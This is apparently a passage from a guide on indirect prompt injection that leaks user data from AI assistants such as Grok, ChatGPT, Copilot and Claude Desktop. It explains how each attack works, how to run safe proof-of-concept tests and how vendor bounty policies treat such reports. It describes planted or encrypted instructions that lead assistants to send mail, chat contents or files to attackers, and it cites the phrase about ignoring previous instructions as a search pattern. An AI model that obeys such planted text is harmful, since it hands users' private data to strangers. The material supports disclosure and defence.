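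According to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026), the victim's only chance to notice was a small label reading "Talked to Gmail", which appeared with the answer after ChatGPT had already read the mail. The "Always ask" setting, which makes ChatGPT get approval before a connected app acts, would have warned them earlier.

OpenAI closed the route by shutting down the store. Six months earlier, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had described a different path out of the same code environment, this one directly to the public internet. OpenAI had blocked the obvious connection, but the data left through a service that the environment still needed, as with Copilot's sandbox.

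### Grok: instructions that arrived encrypted

Adversa AI, which sells security for AI agents, got past Grok's filters by encrypting the attack instructions. The company's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes a web page that contains encrypted text, the key, and directions for decrypting it. When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, Grok ran the decryption in its own Python environment, which produced the attacker's instructions.

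An injection classifier reads text but doesn't run code, so it received an unreadable block beside a harmless-looking request. Attackers have long disguised instructions with simple codes such as letter substitution, but a language model can often read those directly. Strong encryption forces the model to run a program, so the instructions first become readable in the output of Grok's own code. Xakep's *Исследователи обошли защиту Grok и Gemini, отправляя ИИ зашифрованные промпты* (2026) reports that the filter did not check the decrypted instructions.

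Adversa argues that the model also treats such output as more trustworthy than a fetched page. Ye and colleagues' work on how models confuse the sources of text makes this plausible, but Adversa reports no test of the same instructions without encryption and does not establish whether a weaker code would also have got through.

The instructions told Grok to create an additional "decryption key" made up of the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and everything the user had typed in the conversation. Grok then opened a web address containing this "key", which sent it to the attacker. The researchers did not test whether the attack could reach other chats or Grok's stored memory, so the known loss is smaller than in the attacks on mailboxes, unless the conversation itself was sensitive.

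The Grok attack only partly worked on Gemini. Gemini decrypted and followed the instructions, and Adversa used this to make it produce forbidden content. The Grok method of sending data out failed, however. Rony Utevsky, the Adversa researcher behind the attack, explained in The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* that Gemini's Python environment cannot access outside websites.

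Xakep reports that about 40% of 20 attempts since June on the web version of Grok 4.5 Fast extracted data. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Most failures happened because Grok made decryption mistakes, and few because it recognised an attack.

Adversa calls the result "a true zero-click outcome", which is accurate if the user was already going to ask for a summary of that page. But an email reaches the victim's mailbox whether or not they want it, whereas here the victim has to choose the attacker's page. If the attacker sends the victim a link and suggests asking Grok about it, the attack is closer to one-click. An attacker might instead plant the text on a site that many people already ask about, but Adversa did not demonstrate that.

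xAI acknowledged the report of 3 June 2026 but gave no date for a fix and did not answer messages on 4 and 10 August, and Adversa could still reproduce the leak on 19 August, the day before it published an account without the working attack text.

### Have attackers used such leaks?

None of the accounts of these four leaks names a real victim. Assodigitale's *Grok può esfiltrare dati personali tramite istruzioni cifrate nascoste nel web* (2026) reported in August that no real exploitation of the Grok flaw was publicly known. The reliability of such a statement depends on how much of the evidence the speaker can see. A vendor can search its own records for traces of an attack, provided it kept the right ones for long enough, so Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak affected no customers carries some weight. Cato's statement that it knows of no customers affected by ReLeak mainly means that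 nobody has told it of any.

Customers are poorly placed to detect these leaks. A company whose employee fell victim to ShadowLeak would have had no record of the request that leaked the data, because it never crossed the company's network. In the Check Point case, the evidence would have been in an internal store that OpenAI has since shut down. Adversa advises organisations that run AI agents to record every tool call, including the actual values it contained, because otherwise they can't find out what an agent had read before it acted.

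Most of those who found these flaws also earn money from concern about such attacks. Radware's account ends by inviting readers to join the trial of its protection product. Adversa reports that its platform stopped the encrypted attack when the company tried the same chain against a coding agent. Of the three researchers behind the Gemini attacks, two work at universities and the third at SafeBreach, a security company. OpenAI and Google accepted the reports and changed their products, so these commercial interests are little reason to doubt that the flaws existed, but they are a good reason to check claims that an attack is the first of its kind or needs no user action.

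Two studies from 2026 looked for hidden instructions on the open web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. They reviewed the matches, partly by hand, and discarded more than half because the pages were tutorials, documentation or news. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about eight pages in every million.

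Few of these injections looked like attacks by outsiders. Site operators had placed 81% themselves, and visitors had left under 2% in comments and similar posts. Many of the instructions were meant to keep AI systems away from a site's content, expose automated visitors or improve a site's reputation.

Google searched the same archive and reported in April 2026 that it had found only a small number of attempts to steal data, none of them sophisticated. It gave the example of a website author running an experiment. It saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. Injections it classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not give the starting number. Google makes one of the assistants at risk, so it benefits from a reassuring result, though it also predicted that attacks would soon become more common and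 more skilled. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found a similar mixture of harmless and malicious injections.

Both searches began with known phrases, so they would have missed the method that worked best on Copilot, which was to word the instruction as an ordinary business request with no mention of ignoring previous instructions. Phrase searches also catch harmless text. For example, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens its article on real-world injections with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the commands quoted further down.

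Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obeyed injected instructions when summarising web pages, in 5,200 trials on 13 models. The rate reached 8% for smaller models given plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved. These low rates apply to the kind of injections people leave on websites. Radware's first attempts on ChatGPT also failed, but it kept rewording them until it found a method that worked every time.

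No comparable public measurement exists for email, the route into Copilot and Deep Research, because researchers can't search other people's mailboxes the way they search the web. The best evidence is Barracuda's report, which shows that criminals send real people emails containing hidden instructions, though for phishing rather than to make the assistant send data out.

Lists of incidents don't settle the matter either. Brodt and colleagues state that at least 21 of the 36 cases they collected passed through four or more of the seven attack stages they distinguish, though elsewhere the same paper gives the figure as fifteen. That count measures how elaborate the attacks had become, and most were demonstrations. The OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classes Adversa's demonstration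 as an event "directly linked to harm", including the theft of passwords. The monitor carries a notice that its content does not represent the OECD's official views. Adversa's account mentions no stolen passwords. The claim may have come from press coverage such as SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), which mentioned the Grok flaw alongside a separate attack that had made Copilot leak a password.

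## Proving a leak without exposing anyone's data

A finder can prove a leak without touching real data by owning the attacker's account, the victim's account, the data, and the server that receives it. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) studied leaks from AI agents this way. The secret was a made-up string that unlocked nothing, and their agent's tools only recorded what the model tried to send. When they tested a live product, ChatGPT, they used their own account and a destination they owned.

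### The procedure, step by step

The finder starts by reading the vendor's testing rules, because breaking them can mean losing the vendor's legal protection. Microsoft encourages researchers to attack AI systems inside their own tenant, an organisation's separate area of Microsoft's cloud. It forbids them to access other people's data, generate excessive automated traffic, or exploit a flaw beyond an initial proof of concept. A finder who skips the rules could easily break the one on traffic by letting an AI agent send thousands of test emails.

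The test needs two new accounts, one to send the malicious email and one to receive it. An employer's tenant is a poor place to test, because the researcher can't know in advance which colleagues' files the assistant will retrieve and possibly leak. In its 2026 Copilot bounty program, Microsoft asked researchers to put "MSOBB" in the account or tenant name where possible, to mark it as used for security research.

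Next, the finder plants dummy data in the victim's account, such as an invented contract price beside a random string of twelve characters. The string proves that the data came from the account and was not made up by the model, as a triager may otherwise suspect. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes telling OpenAI that ChatGPT had shown him what looked like another person's medical information, without any prompt injection. OpenAI closed the report as not reproducible, but later reopened it, fixed a flaw and paid him $2,000. It never confirmed that the information was real, although the abstract states that it did.

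A model is very unlikely to invent a string that matches the random one planted in the data. A twelve-character string with 16 possible characters in each position has about 280 trillion possible values. The planted string must not appear in the malicious email, because then its arrival at the server would not prove a leak. Each planted item also needs its own string, so that the log shows which item leaked.

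The data should go only to a server the finder runs. A public service for capturing web requests is quicker to set up, but its operator can read whatever arrives. The finder should leave the server running after the chat ends, in case the data arrives late, as it could through ReLeak's file route.

The finder also makes the same request without the malicious email in the mailbox. Rahman and Kim counted an attack as successful only if the secret leaked with the email present and did not leak without it. Without this comparison, a finder might mistake a normal feature of the product for a leak.

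One planted string arriving at the server proves the flaw, and the finder should then stop. A safe test requests only the planted item, rather than the most sensitive item in the context as EchoLeak did, so that a mistake in the setup is less likely to release something else. Reading more mail would break Microsoft's rules, even though it would make the report more dramatic.

Those rules also require finders to report a flaw immediately, and they don't make clear whether repeating the same test on one's own account counts as going too far. A finder who wants to measure a success rate can send the report after the first leak, ask about repeating the test, and add the results later.

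Microsoft tells researchers who accidentally access someone else's data to stop, notify the company, delete the data, mention the access in their report and not share the data with anyone. Researchers can still record the time, the conversation and the general kind of data, which may help the vendor search its own records.

The finder logs every attempt, including the failures, because a success rate can't be calculated from the successes alone. Each entry should give the time, the exact user request, the product and any relevant settings.

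The last step is to delete what the test collected. The finder must delete any real data immediately, but the dummy data and logs are worth keeping until the vendor closes the case, because its staff may have questions. The finder should also remove the malicious email from the test mailbox between experiments. Otherwise, the assistant may retrieve it again and cause a leak that the finder blames on something else.

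### Why the finder should repeat the test

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so the same email and request may leak data on one attempt and not on the next. This makes triage harder, because many vendors reject reports that their staff can't reproduce. For *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues collected 9,942 published reports from the bounty platform HackerOne, including 1,400 that vendors had not accepted. The reasons they list for rejecting information-disclosure reports include that nobody could reproduce the problem and that the report didn't demonstrate any effect on security.

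Suppose a finder runs the same test 20 times and the string arrives seven times. The observed rate is 35%, but with so few trials the true rate could be quite different. Rahman and Kim calculate the plausible range with the Wilson interval. For an observed rate p in n trials, its centre and half-width are:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The centre is 0.374 and the half-width is 0.193, so the interval runs from about 18% to 57%. The simpler textbook formula is unreliable when the observed success rate is near 0% or 100%. If all 20 trials failed, it would give an interval of 0% to 0%, even though 20 failures don't prove that the attack can never work.

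If an attack works 35% of the time, a triager who tries it three times has a 27% chance of seeing no leak. Seven tries give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the true rate is only 18%, the triager needs about fifteen tries for the same chance. The reporter should therefore say how many attempts to make. Some vendors also set a minimum success rate. OpenAI's safety bounty program, for example, requires attacks of this kind to work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026).

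An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each of ten emails has an independent 35% chance of causing a leak, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.65¹⁰, or about 98.7%. Even at 18% per email, it is about 86%.

Real attempts are not fully independent. If the assistant reads all ten emails while preparing one summary, the attacker may get only one real chance, and if a classifier blocks the wording, sending it again won't help. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent attempts would have given about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government agency NIST, reports that average success across five malicious tasks rose from 57% on one attempt to 80%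 after 25. Some of those tasks were much harder than others, so repetition helped less than the average suggests.

Even so, a low success rate per attempt does not mean the risk is low. A 4.7% chance grew to 63% with repeated attempts. An attacker can also write to more people, so at a 1% success rate, emails to 1,000 employees would cause about ten leaks.

The success rate also depends heavily on the injection's wording. Rahman and Kim rewrote one successful injection in five ways and found success rates from 0% to 100%, averaging 52%. A finder should keep the wording fixed across trials and report the result as the rate for that wording, since an attacker may find wording that succeeds more often.

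### How the data requested changes the result

The finder's choice of dummy data can determine whether the test leaks anything. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, tested this with AgentDojo, a framework that simulates AI agents using tools such as email and banking. A fictitious banking agent carried out 16 ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill. During each task, it met a hidden instruction to email the customer's personal data to an attacker. The instruction came in four versions, which asked for:

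- personal data without a password
- a password and one other item
- a password and two other items
- a password alone

The researchers tried every combination on six models. Most models leaked something about 20% of the time, and Llama-4 did so about 40% of the time. The version that didn't ask for a password worked best, reaching 93% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The version that asked only for a password failed on every model except Llama-4. When the request combined a password with one other item, models often sent the other item but not the password. Only GPT-3.5 and Llama-4 revealed the password in that version, in three and two of the 16 tasks respectively (18.75% and 12.5%).

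GPT-4o's overall leak rate of 7.8% corresponds to five leaks in 64 combinations. If each combination ran only once, the Wilson interval is about 3% to 17%. The sample scoring code also counts a value as leaked if it appears anywhere in the agent's output, so some of the leaks may be data that the agent repeated to its own user, which would not have reached an attacker. A finder avoids this problem by counting only strings that arrive at the server.

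The researchers expanded the test from 16 tasks to 48, and GPT-4o leaked most often when the user was already asking for account information or changing login details. The researchers put the average attack success rate at around 15%, though the figure in their results table is 11.4% for GPT-4o without added defences. Repeating the user's request after every tool call had stopped every attack on the original 16 tasks, but 7.3% of attacks succeeded against this defence on the larger set.

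A finder who plants only a fake password may wrongly conclude that the assistant is safe. Rahman and Kim saw a similar effect in GPT-4o, which never leaked the secret when the injected text called it a credential. It is better to plant an invented address and contract price as well, and to test each item separately. The report should also explain that the dummy items stand in for real ones, because Zheng and colleagues found that vendors dismiss exposed test credentials that have no real security implications.

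### How newer models do

Alizadeh and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old. The best current models resist attacks much better, but current models vary widely. The security company Gray Swan runs a widely used test of indirect prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results in which attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt against Opus 5 and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% within 15 attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

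Gray Swan's newest figures, from December 2026, give the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. These tests don't repeat the banking study, so they don't show whether newer models still protect passwords better than addresses.

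Test results depend as much on the attacker as on the model. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of direct injections by OpenAI's automated attacker. That is far below the 20% in the other test, but the tests used different attacks and counted attempts differently.

A model's score is also a poor guide to the security of a product built on it. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded 3.7% of the time without added safeguards. With them, no attacks succeeded across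 129 scenarios.

Rahman and Kim saw an even larger gap. Some of their attacks worked every time on GPT-4o when sent directly through OpenAI's developer interface, but none of 48 valid trials worked on ChatGPT. Success against the model alone therefore doesn't prove a leak in the product. With 48 failures, the true success rate on ChatGPT could still be as high as about 7%.

### What a good report contains

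A triager should be able to repeat the test from the report alone. The report needs:

- **The product and conditions:** the app, the type of account, the date, and any settings or connected services the attack needs.
- **The path of the leak:** the entry route, the data within the assistant's reach, and the exit channel.
- **The user's actions:** the exact request that triggers the leak, and confirmation that the user clicked and approved nothing else.
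- **The smallest demonstration that shows impact:** ideally one email from an outside account, one ordinary request, and one planted string arriving at the finder's server. The finder removes everything the attack doesn't need, which helps the vendor find the cause.
- **The success rate:** the number of trials and leaks, the results of the clean runs, and how many attempts a triager should make.
- **The evidence:** server log entries and identifiers for the conversations. For its Copilot program, Microsoft asked for the conversation ID and a description of how the finder would expect the system to behave.
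- **Any accidental access:** what kind of real data the finder saw, and confirmation that the finder deleted it.

The demonstration should leak data from one account to another. Finders who only trick an assistant into showing them their own data have not shown that anyone else is at risk.

It is less obvious how precisely to name the kinds of data at risk. Naming them helps the vendor judge severity, since a leak of display names is less urgent than a leak of medical records. It also helps customers decide what to check after the vendor publishes the flaw. But if the flaw is still open, attackers can use a public list to decide what to ask for, and an unusual category, combined with a date and a place, can identify a person.

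Naming a category of data can make a report sound more certain than it is. Uzonyi left out the patient's name and identifiers but described the material as protected health information, a classification OpenAI had not confirmed. In the private report, a finder should name each kind of data and say whether they demonstrated the leak with dummy data or inferred the risk from what the assistant can read. Before a fix, any public statement can use a broad description such as "data in the user's mailbox".

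## Finding out whether the vendor will treat it as a vulnerability

A vendor can reproduce a leak, agree with every step in the report and still decide that it isn't a vulnerability. Finders can often predict that decision from the vendor's disclosure policy. The relevant parts are the products it covers, the kinds of flaw the vendor accepts, the exclusions, and any conditions, such as a minimum success rate.

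Vendors often give similar names to different products. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer version of Copilot, which researchers must test with a personal account. EchoLeak and ReLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which runs on work and school accounts. Microsoft ran a bounty for that product from 17 February to 18 March 2026, but only for researchers taking part in a live hacking event. A finder can still report a Microsoft 365 Copilot leak, since Microsoft checks every report for eligibility under its other programs, but can't count on the consumer program's rewards.

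Policies also change often. Microsoft revised its consumer Copilot rules 15 times between April 2024 and April 2026, so a finder should save a copy of the rules on the day of the report.

### What AI vendors' policies cover

The widest survey of these policies is *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a University of Edinburgh study published at USENIX Security, a leading security conference. It covered 264 companies that the market research firm Gartner lists as sellers of AI products. Piao, Li and Woods looked for each company's policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through web searches, and found 168 documents. The policies of 48 companies explicitly mentioned AI flaws, which the researchers sorted by type and by whether the company accepted reports about them. They also used archived copies to trace how these policies had changed up to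 August 2025.

A study of 264 vendors found no reporting channel for 96 of them (36%). Another 40% ran bounty programs, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 8% gave only a contact address. Only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among companies that make their own models, 48% mentioned AI flaws and 8% lacked a channel.

The kinds of flaw that bear most on data leaks, and two that vendors often refuse, came out as follows:

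| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 |
| Data leakage from a model | 4 | 2 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (the model inventing facts) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors nearly always accept a flaw when their policy describes the harm, such as one customer reading another's data, but they are less consistent when it names a technique. A zero-click leak can be described by its technique, prompt injection, or by its harm, access to someone else's data, so a finder has good reason to open the report with the harm. The evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers counted statements in policies and did not follow any reports through triage. The counts are also small, with only 14 mentions of prompt injection among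 264 vendors.

Piao and colleagues also collected the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI flaws:

- eight vendors wanted a demonstrable effect on security
- seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a language model
- five objected that such flaws can't be reproduced reliably
- four accepted the risk as low
- two argued that they could not patch the flaw

A finder can show that the attack has an effect by sending a planted string from a victim's test account to the finder's own server, and can show that it is reproducible by measuring how often it succeeds. It is harder to answer a vendor's claim that the behaviour is normal or impossible to patch, and the disputes below are about those claims.

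The researchers classed the vendors as proactive, silent or restrictive. Of the 46 proactive vendors, nine, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encouraged AI reports and explained what they wanted. Another 29 added AI products or flaws to their existing lists, and eight sent AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel. The silent group was the largest, with 115 vendors whose policies did not mention AI. The restrictive group of 103 included the 96 vendors without a channel and seven that refused AI reports outright.

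A silent policy isn't a refusal. Piao and colleagues list Cursor, an AI code editor, among the vendors with silent policies, although it had already patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. If the policy is silent, the finder can describe the leak in terms it already covers, such as unauthorised access to data. Piao and colleagues also had no access to private programs, so their survey probably understates what vendors accept.

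### What Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic accept

All four companies accept reports of a prompt injection that leaks another person's data, but their conditions and rewards differ.

**Microsoft** publishes a severity table for AI flaws. It rates an injection that lets an attacker take another user's data as Critical if it needs no user interaction and Important if it needs one or more clicks. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft calls this a content-related issue, which typically earns no bounty. Microsoft also excludes flaws that require "extensive or unlikely user actions". A leak triggered by "summarise my unread mail" should easily avoid that exclusion, but one that needs an odd question about one supplier might not.

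Microsoft's consumer program pays $2,000 to $8,000 for a Critical prompt injection, depending on the quality of the report. The maximum is $12,000 for Critical information disclosure, $20,000 for server-side request forgery and $30,000 for code injection. If a report qualifies in several categories, Microsoft pays the highest single award. Varonis classed the Bing relay in SearchLeak as server-side request forgery. If Microsoft classed a Critical leak in consumer Copilot the same way, the maximum award would rise from $8,000 to $20,000. Microsoft decides the category, but a finder who traces each fault in the chain gives its staff a reason to consider the higher one. At a live hacking event in 2025, Microsoft doubled the award for injections that took a user's data without any user interaction.

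**Google** started a reward program for AI flaws in October 2025, which *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced. According to OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, one of the program's examples of a qualifying flaw is an injection that summarises all of a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker's account. This closely resembles Maria's case. SecurityWeek reports that Google pays up to $15,000 for leaks of sensitive data from its flagship and standard products and up to $10,000 for leaks from its other products. An attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product can earn $20,000.

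Google explained in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* why it had excluded jailbreaks from its earlier rewards. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who performs it, so its effect on users is hard to judge. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same flaw, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report each flaw.

**OpenAI** changed its position after the Edinburgh survey. In August 2025 it still sent model problems to an unpaid channel, saying they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". In March 2026 it opened a Safety Bug Bounty that covers cases where a third party's text hijacks a victim's agent and leaks the victim's sensitive information. The flaw must be able to cause material harm, and OpenAI must be able to fix it through clear steps, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down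 on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. OpenAI won't pay for what it calls "requests for general product improvements". Awards go up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

OpenAI also has a separate security program that pays much more. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that a critical flaw in ChatGPT can earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. OpenAI uses this program for flaws that let users access data beyond their permissions, and its staff can move reports between the two programs. Check Point found a shared store in ChatGPT that let one account read data from another's session. That flaw seems closer to the security program, while ShadowLeak fits the safety program's description almost exactly.

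The safety program's requirement that an attack work at least half the time would have excluded some real leaks. A ChatGPT flaw that worked about 40% of the time, as Adversa's attack on Grok did, would fall short, even though repeated attempts would make it dangerous. An attack that meets the requirement could also appear to miss it by chance. If an attack works 60% of the time and a triager tries it five times, there is a 32% chance that it works no more than twice. A finder who runs 20 trials needs at least 15 leaks for the Wilson interval, a plausible range for the true success rate, to lie entirely above 50%.

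**Anthropic** clarified its position when it reversed its refusal of an October 2025 report from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who had found a way to steal data through Claude's code interpreter. Anthropic limited which internet addresses code in the interpreter could contact, but it allowed its own API. Instructions hidden in a document could make Claude save the user's data to a file and upload it through that API to the attacker's Anthropic account, using the attacker's access key. As with the Teams service in EchoLeak, the data would leave through a trusted service that could also send data to an outsider.

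Rehberger wrote on his blog that Anthropic closed his report within about an hour as a model safety issue, which put it outside the security program. After he published the attack, Anthropic told him that such leaks were in scope and that it had closed the report by mistake because of a fault in its process. The whole exchange took five days. The attack is easy to mistake for a safety problem because it begins with the model obeying text it shouldn't, but it ends with an attacker getting the user's files.

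| Vendor | Is the leak in scope? | Main conditions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes. Critical if zero-click, Important if it needs clicks | Must affect someone other than the attacker, without unlikely user actions | Up to $8,000 as a prompt injection in consumer Copilot, more if another category fits |
| Google | Yes | Leak of sensitive data, with the sum depending on the product | Up to $15,000 |
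| OpenAI | Yes | Must work at least half the time, cause material harm and have a clear fix | Up to $7,500 in the safety program, more if the security program takes it |
| Anthropic | Yes, as it confirmed to Rehberger in 2025 | None stated in that reply | None stated in that reply |

Finders will soon be able to compare their reports with ones Google has accepted. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company will automatically publish reports that are submitted from 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more. It will publish them at least 30 days after the fix and expects the first to appear in early 2027. Many accepted leaks should earn enough to qualify. Refused reports will stay private, so finders will still have to guess what Google turns away.

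### The line between fooling a model and harming a victim

Microsoft rejects injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker, and OpenAI and Google exclude ordinary jailbreaks for similar reasons. Google applied the same test to other AI flaws. Under its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which the 2025 program replaced, tampering with a model's training data counted only if the model's output then changed a victim's account or data.

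This makes sense for a bounty program, since nobody loses anything when a user persuades a chatbot to swear. It also lets finders check their own reports by asking who the victim is and what they lost.

Some harm falls between the two categories. In the phishing emails that Barracuda described, no data leaves through the assistant, and the attacker only influences its answer. Under Microsoft's table, that looks like a content-related issue, although the attacker may end up with the victim's password. Anyone reporting such a case needs to show every step up to the loss, and the vendor may still refuse it because the victim had to click.

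### Cursor, Claude Desktop and "shared responsibility"

Even when there is a clear victim, a vendor may argue that the customer let the attacker in. Cursor said this in 2026 when Mindgard, an AI security company, reported a flaw that let an attacker run code on a developer's computer. That flaw did not depend on a language model, but a vendor could give the same reply to almost any indirect prompt injection.

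When a developer opens a project folder, Cursor looks for Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. Mindgard found that Cursor also looked inside the folder. If an attacker had put a malicious program named git.exe there, Cursor ran it without warning the developer or asking permission. Developers often open strangers' folders to review a proposed change or investigate a bug.

Mindgard reported this flaw in Cursor in December 2025, and someone reproduced it through HackerOne. Mindgard writes in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that it published the details because there was still no fix or advisory after more than six months and nearly 200 Cursor releases. Cursor explained its position publicly only after that. It told reporters that under its "shared responsibility model", customers decide what code, prompts and tools to bring into Cursor, and Cursor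 gives them controls to manage the risk. Its bounty generally excludes flaws that depend on malicious material already in the customer's environment, according to The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility*. Cursor also considered the report outside its definition of a security issue, though it admitted that it should have told Mindgard so directly.

The control Cursor recommended, Workspace Trust, restricts what can happen in a folder the developer hasn't marked as safe. Mindgard replied that Cursor leaves this setting off by default and that the restricted mode disables the AI features people use Cursor for. It also doubted that the setting would stop this particular attack, since Cursor had not shown that it did. Makers of other tools, including Git LFS and GitPython, had fixed the same kind of flaw by searching for Git only in trusted places. Mindgard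 sells AI security, so it gains from the publicity, but anyone can check Cursor's default setting and the other tools' advisories.

Anthropic made a similar argument about Claude Desktop, its app for personal computers. Users can install extensions that let Claude work with other programs, and these run with the user's permissions. In February 2026 the security company LayerX showed that an event in the victim's Google Calendar could contain instructions for Claude. When the user asked Claude to check the calendar and take care of whatever was there, Claude downloaded and ran the attacker's code through an extension. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Anthropic declined to fix it, saying that the flaw fell outside its current threat model, the set of attacks it commits to defending against. It reasoned that users choose which extensions to install and what to let them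 do.

### The vendors' case, and where it fails

Vendors have good reasons to refuse some of these reports. The customer usually knows far more than the vendor about where a folder or document came from. Cursor can't inspect every code repository, and an editor that opened only approved folders would be of little use. People install a Claude extension that runs commands because they want Claude to run commands. A vendor that removed every ability an attacker could misuse would also remove the features customers want. Cloud companies have long divided responsibility in a similar way, securing the servers while customers decide who gets a password.

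The argument is stronger because neither David C nor Google expects a complete fix for prompt injection. If a vendor accepted "the model followed instructions in a document" as a vulnerability, it would also have to accept and pay for reports of each new wording, and none of the repairs would change how the model works. Google already receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, which it attributes to researchers using AI agents to find flaws and write them up.

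These reasons are much weaker when the user did not choose the malicious material. In EchoLeak, the employer bought Copilot and the employee asked it a question, but neither chose to receive the stranger's email. People who connect a mailbox accept that anyone may write to it, but not that any sender may read the rest of their mail. If opening Outlook had let the sender of any message read the whole inbox, Microsoft could hardly have blamed its customers for receiving email. It did not make that argument about Copilot, and it fixed the flaw on its own servers.

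A vendor also has little basis for holding users responsible for defaults it chose for them. The Gemini researchers assumed that most people leave their calendar open to invitations from strangers because that is the default. Cursor's Workspace Trust setting is also the vendor's default. Customers share responsibility only if the product makes clear that they have a decision to make and lets them refuse without losing its main function. A developer who opens a folder in Cursor chooses the folder but has no reason to think that opening it will run a program.

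The Claude Desktop case is harder to judge. The user installed the extension, presumably knowing that it could run commands, and then gave Claude an open-ended request about the calendar. But a stranger wrote the calendar event, and the user never agreed to let its author use the extension. Anthropic's argument addresses the decision to install the extension but not the decision to obey this event. Claude could let the user make that second decision by asking for confirmation before it runs a command suggested by outside text. A vendor can reasonably hesitate to add confirmations, because they are inconvenient and people who see them often may stop reading them, but Google added them to Gemini for sensitive actions after the calendar attacks.

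Even if nobody can stop a model from following hidden instructions, engineers can usually close the route by which data leaves, as Microsoft did after ReLeak and OpenAI did with its shared store. Vendors therefore sometimes make too much of the argument that prompt injection can't be fixed. In Cursor's case there was no language model to fix, and other companies had already published the repair. A vendor can fairly refuse a report whose only finding is that the model obeyed hidden instructions, but it has much less excuse when the report identifies a filter or relay it could repair.

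### What a finder can do after a refusal

A refusal may mean that the vendor won't pay, that it doesn't consider the flaw a vulnerability, or that it doesn't intend to change anything. The finder should ask which it means and request the answer in writing. Mindgard's complaint about Cursor was mostly about the third. Mindgard accepted that Cursor could decide what its bounty covered, but thought customers needed a fix whether or not anybody got paid. Microsoft may credit a finder publicly if a report leads to a fix, even when it pays no bounty.

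**Restating the impact.** Suppose the finder of Maria's leak wrote, "The assistant follows hidden instructions in emails." A triager could answer that this is a known limitation of language models. A better version would read: "Anyone who knows a user's email address can get contract prices from that user's mailbox when the user asks for a summary of unread mail. The data leaves because the chat window loads images from any web address. Restricting those addresses would stop this attack." This version names the victim, the loss and the ordinary request that triggers it. It also suggests a specific repair, which OpenAI's rules require and which makes it harder for the vendor to claim that nothing can be done.

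The restatement has to stay accurate. A finder who calls a leak zero-click when it needs a click may get past the first triager but will lose credibility when an engineer reproduces it.

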